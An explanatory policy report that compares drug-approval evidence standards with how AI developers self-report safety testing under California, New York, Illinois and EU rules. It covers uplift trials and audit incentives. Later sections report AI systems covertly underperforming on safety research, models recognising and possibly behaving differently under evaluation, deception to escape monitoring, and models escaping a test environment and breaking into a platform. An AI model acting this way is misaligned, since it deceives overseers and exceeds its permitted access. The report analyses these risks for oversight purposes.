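The regulator can also ask for a small randomised control group. The MHRA draft recommended this because even a small group shows whether the outside patients are comparable, though it would not reveal every bias. In the cancer example, the external controls' apparent progression rate was 47% when the true rate was 40%, a bias of 7 points. With 50 randomised controls, a conventional test would detect a bias four times out of five only if it were at least about 20 points.

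Fifty randomised controls would be more useful for checking the language model. Radiologists would measure these patients' tumours on the trial's schedule, and many of the patients would also have ordinary clinic notes. The regulator could have the model read those notes and compare its answers with the radiologists' for the same patients. That would measure the model's errors directly and show the direction of any bias.

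### Strictness and flexibility in rare diseases

Suppose an effective drug would give patients a benefit b each year, and a useless one would cost them h through side effects, expense and other treatments they forgo. If p is the probability that the drug works, approving it does more good than harm when

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently p > h / (b + h).

If a useless drug does a quarter as much harm as an effective one does good, the regulator should approve any drug with more than a 20% chance of working. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. The best argument for flexibility is that the threshold depends on this ratio. People with a fatal disease and no other treatment have little to lose from a drug with mild side effects that fails and much to gain from one that works, so their threshold should be lower. Brain surgery or a gene therapy that damages the liver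 would raise it again.

Wrongly refusing a drug also does harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients the drug would have saved, whereas somebody might notice the patients harmed by a mistaken approval.

Advocates of strictness can accept all this and still object that rarity does not make a comparison more reliable. A regulator may reasonably accept a lower p for a desperate disease, but has no reason to believe that p is higher than it is. The table shows how likely a drug that passes is to work, assuming that an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing.

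| Share of tested drugs that work | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a drug that passes works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.5% (a sound randomised trial) | 89% |
| 1 in 5 | 25% (a moderately biased comparison) | 44% |
| 1 in 5 | 50% (a badly biased comparison) | 29% |
| 1 in 20 | 25% | 14% |

With a threshold of 20%, the regulator should approve the drug in the first three rows, even on a badly biased comparison. But if sponsors learn that moderately biased comparisons succeed, they have reason to submit worse drugs. Once only one in 20 works, as in the last row, approval does more harm than good. Accepting a biased comparison can therefore be right for one application but wrong as a general policy. It can also hinder other companies, because a useless drug that becomes standard treatment makes it harder to recruit patients for trials of other drugs.

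The case for flexibility is weakest when the disease's rarity is the only argument for it. It is strongest when the regulator has another reason to believe the drug works, such as a well-understood genetic cause of the disease, and the sponsor had little room to choose its controls.

### Does conditional approval work?

Conditional approval gives patients a drug now, and a later trial is meant to correct any mistake. When an accelerated approval, the American version, also relies on an external control, the regulator risks both that the comparison is wrong and that the surrogate endpoint does not predict any benefit.

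The confirmatory trials have often been late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 drug applications with accelerated approval and unfinished confirmatory trials, of which 35 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Correction can take years, as it did with Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011. In a trial of 1,708 women, reported in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, a difference easily explained by chance. The drug stayed on the market until 2023.

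In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of them. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. The other 26 uses were not necessarily worthless, since some trials had not finished and others measured only tumour growth, but in more than half of the cases the required trials had not given a clear answer.

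The 20% threshold above rises if the confirmatory trial runs late. Suppose a randomised trial would take three years if the FDA withheld approval. If the FDA instead approves the drug now, and the confirmatory trial also takes three years with prompt withdrawal after a failure, the threshold stays at 20%. But approval can slow the trial, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor are reluctant to risk a placebo. If the trial takes six years and withdrawal another two, an effective drug still gives patients only three more years of benefit than waiting would, while a useless one harms them for eight, so the threshold doubles to 40%. A drug that passed the badly biased comparison has a 29% chance of working, so it would be worth approving with a three-year trial but not with these delays.

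The sponsor has little reason to hurry. If a drug earns $300 million a year, each year without a result is worth $300 million to a company that doubts its own product. In 2022, Congress addressed part of this problem by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, giving it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs, and requiring companies to report progress every six months. "Under way" needs a strict definition, because a trial that has enrolled all its patients is much more likely to be completed after approval than one that has only started at its first hospital. Even in a fully enrolled trial, participants on placebo may still leave to get the drug.

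The European Union's conditional approvals last one year, and the company has to apply to renew them. A regulator could go further and set a date on which the approval lapses unless the company has submitted results from a randomised trial. The company would then lose money by delaying the trial. Officials would have to let the approval end even if patients asked them to extend it. For a rare disease, they would also need to be sure beforehand that there were enough patients to complete the trial. If there are too few, the regulator should make its first decision on the assumption that no confirmatory evidence will follow.

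## Safety evidence that AI developers submit about their own models

Unlike drug laws, the main laws on advanced AI models do not require a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases a product. Developers test their own models, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and publish an account of the tests at release. They have the same conflict of interest as a drug sponsor, or a bank that estimates its own risk. But a sponsor wants to show that its drug has an effect, while a developer wants to show that its model adds no danger, so some errors, such as missing a real effect, hurt a sponsor but help a developer.

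### What developers have to publish and report

Laws in three American states place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might escape its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or help someone make a biological weapon.

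California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for these risks and responds to them. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary, usually every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

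The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes much the same duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. No other American law requires such an audit, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

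In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Those that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) agree to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They also agree to give their unredacted framework to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The code requires independent outside evaluators as well. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt from this requirement if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

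| Rules | Who checks the safety evidence |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No required outside check; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | No required outside check; a new state office oversees the law and the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028, an auditor hired by the developer checks compliance |
| EU code and AI Act | Outside evaluators, with exemptions; the AI Office can test models itself |

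All these rules leave it to the developer to propose its own danger thresholds, much as if a drug sponsor chose its own endpoint and pass mark. Publishing the framework provides some of the protection of prespecification, because outsiders can see when a threshold changes. But the state laws allow a developer to change a threshold just before a release, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

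The penalties also differ greatly. In all three states, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The deterrence condition implies that a $1 million penalty will not discourage a company from slanting its evidence if a release is worth billions.

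### Harm with the model and harm without it

A claim that a model is safe to release is a claim about a difference. If H is the harm people suffer over some period and E is an average, the model's effect is

E(H if the model is available) − E(H if it is not).

Researchers studying whether a model helps people do something dangerous use the term "uplift" for the difference between what people can do with the model and without it. As with a drug, nobody can observe the same people in both situations at the same time.

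A model's score on a biology exam measures neither term. The model could outscore experts and still add little danger, because the hard part of the work is manual. It could also score badly overall but help a novice past the one step where they were stuck. So the score needs what the FDA calls a context of use.

The three state laws contain a rough version of the comparison. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model provides if people can find it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answers. That is sensible, because otherwise developers could all use each other's models as an excuse.

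But a novice may be unable to use publicly available information. A model with no information beyond what is in textbooks could still help by finding the right page, explaining it and working out why an experiment had failed. A developer that interpreted the exclusion broadly and left such help out of its risk assessment would omit much of what uplift studies are designed to measure.

### A randomised trial with novices

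*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such studies. The researchers registered their plan in advance. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

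Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

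A developer could truthfully summarise this trial as "no significant uplift". But a rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about −9 to +6 percentage points for the difference in completion rate, so the models could have nearly doubled the rate without the trial detecting it.

Having too few participants usually hurts the sponsor of a drug trial, who needs a significant result to show a benefit, but it helps the developer in an uplift trial, where a real danger may not reach statistical significance. A regulator should therefore ask the developer to rule out a harmful effect of a stated size. If the models in fact make no difference, a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of five points.

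The trial also measured only whether people succeeded once they tried. A model could raise total harm by persuading more people to try, even without changing each person's chance of success. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about the much stronger ones available now.

### If the controls had come from an earlier cohort

Suppose a developer gave its model to every participant and used people from an earlier study as the control group. The first row of the table shows the real result for growing cells, and the other two rows use invented cohorts.

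| Control group without language models | Success rate | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, same summer | 55% | 14 points |
| Earlier cohort of biology students | 70% | −1 point |
| Earlier cohort given less time | 40% | 29 points |

The people who used the model, and their results, are the same in every row. A drug sponsor would be tempted to choose the third row, and an AI developer the second. Exchangeability fails in both cases. The developer could make its choice without misreporting anything, for example by describing the students as "participants without professional laboratory experience".

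The internet also changes between cohorts. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so a recent group using "only the internet" may be getting help from a language model, which could hide some of the uplift. An older cohort would avoid this problem but have all the other problems of comparing across cohorts, so it is better to randomise a new control group and block the AI features.

Small increases in risk can also add up if a developer compares each new model only with the previous one. If five successive models each raise novices' success rate by four percentage points, every one would pass a five-point limit, but the total increase would be 20 points. The EU code's "similarly safe" exemption could allow this if a model that qualified for it could then serve as the reference for the next one.

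Developers also have less excuse than drug companies for leaving out a randomised control group. Keeping a language model from a volunteer for a few weeks deprives nobody of treatment, and novices are easy to find. Teaching novices to make a real weapon would be unethical, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks. These tasks are surrogate endpoints, and someone has to show that success on them predicts success at the dangerous task.

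### AI as producer and judge of safety research

AI systems now do some of the research that developers cite as evidence of safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which AI agents acted as researchers. The agents reduced ten kinds of measurable failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

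This is strong evidence that AI can reduce a failure that someone has already defined and can measure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody can yet measure or about much larger models. An agent that tries hundreds of methods against one test may find a method that works only on that test. If the method cuts the rate of sycophantic answers from 30% to 5%, a regulator should measure the rate again on questions the agent never saw.

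Judging which research is worth doing seems to be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks a model to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, and two scored near chance and one below it.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test cannot reliably rank these models. But it gives a regulator no reason to let AI decide whether a developer's safety research is good. The experts' labels may also be wrong, since humans matched them only about three-quarters of the time. A regulator can better use AI for tasks with checkable answers, such as rerunning code or comparing a summary with the underlying results.

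AI systems that do research may also underperform in ways that their reports do not reveal. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. If an AI system searches a new model for dangerous behaviour and finds little, the new model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

A regulator could estimate how many faults an AI tester misses by planting some itself. Suppose it secretly adds 20 faults to a test version of the model, and the tester finds 12 of them along with six that nobody planted. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, those six are about 60% of the real faults, so there are about ten in total and the tester has missed four. Real faults are probably harder to find, in which case the total is likely higher.

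### Where AI models differ from drugs

An AI model is easier to test than a drug in one respect. A tester can reset the model, give it the same task with and without a safeguard, and observe both outcomes, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. This avoids much of the trouble with external controls for questions about the model's own behaviour, but not when the outcome depends on people, as in the uplift trial.

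A developer's evidence is also harder to judge because the product changes so often. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but developers release new models every few months or even weeks. Hong and colleagues ran their trial over one summer, and by the time they published it, newer models had replaced the ones they tested. A regulator could require a quick set of tests for every release and a full trial only when those tests show a large change. This works only if the quick tests predict the result of the full trial, but the biology study found that exam scores did not predict success in the laboratory.

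AI safety evaluations also lack an agreed outcome to measure. Drug regulators can count deaths, but AI regulators cannot wait for a catastrophe before judging whether a model is safe. Developers instead use substitutes such as test scores, expert opinion and simulated tasks, and no later trial checks whether these substitutes predict actual harm. Two developers can also use the same word for a risk but measure different things, so the regulator cannot compare their figures.

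A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Newer models may well be better at this.

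A regulator has to allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, although recognition alone does not prove that it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. A thousand tests would reveal about two failures instead of 20, and running more of them would not correct the error. Tests built from real users' requests would be harder to recognise, but they raise privacy problems.

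The state laws require a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. This exception avoids penalizing developers for testing thoroughly, but it also means the state may learn of early warnings only through the developers' own summaries.

Finally, the regulator may not have the people or the computing power to check developers' evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's Attorney General set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

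The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a regulator has to know what to ask about. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report).

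Companies' advantage over regulators seems to come mainly from tests that only they can run and information that only they can see. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American AI rules and requests for information, and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, so companies were not overwhelming officials with research. Universities and campaign groups can supply published studies but not the results of tests on an unreleased model.

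### Independent audits and who pays for them

The best argument for audits is that a developer's account of its own tests may be incomplete, and an auditor with access to its records could find out. The auditor could discover that the developer skipped a test its framework required, or ran a test five times and published the best result, which outsiders could not discover from the published summary alone. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work.

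The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. However, the same part of the law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a determined auditor could argue that checking compliance means examining the safety studies themselves.

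It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the law creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but lack experience with AI models. Specialist testing organisations understand the models, but many have research ties to the developers. The columnists run an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new auditing profession, but they describe the gap accurately.

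Developers reasonably worry that an auditor's notes could help a thief or a rival. Illinois lets them require auditors to work on their premises and bar them from taking notes. But an auditor without notes will struggle to document a problem, and the law guarantees the state only a redacted copy of the report. A yearly audit may also come after the developer has replaced the model. A clean report could make officials less watchful than they would be with no audit.

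The most serious objection is that developers choose and pay their own auditors, as they do in Illinois. There, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A bill in the New York State Senate would also require yearly outside verification and let the developer hire the verifier.

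*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution in response.

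The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Repeat measurements probably mattered a lot, and it is easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to repeat a judgement that a company "substantially complied". An AI audit would therefore work better if it included some results that a second team could reproduce, for example by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests on the same version of the model.

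Paying auditors centrally would not require a new source of money. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. If legislators changed the rules, either state could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.
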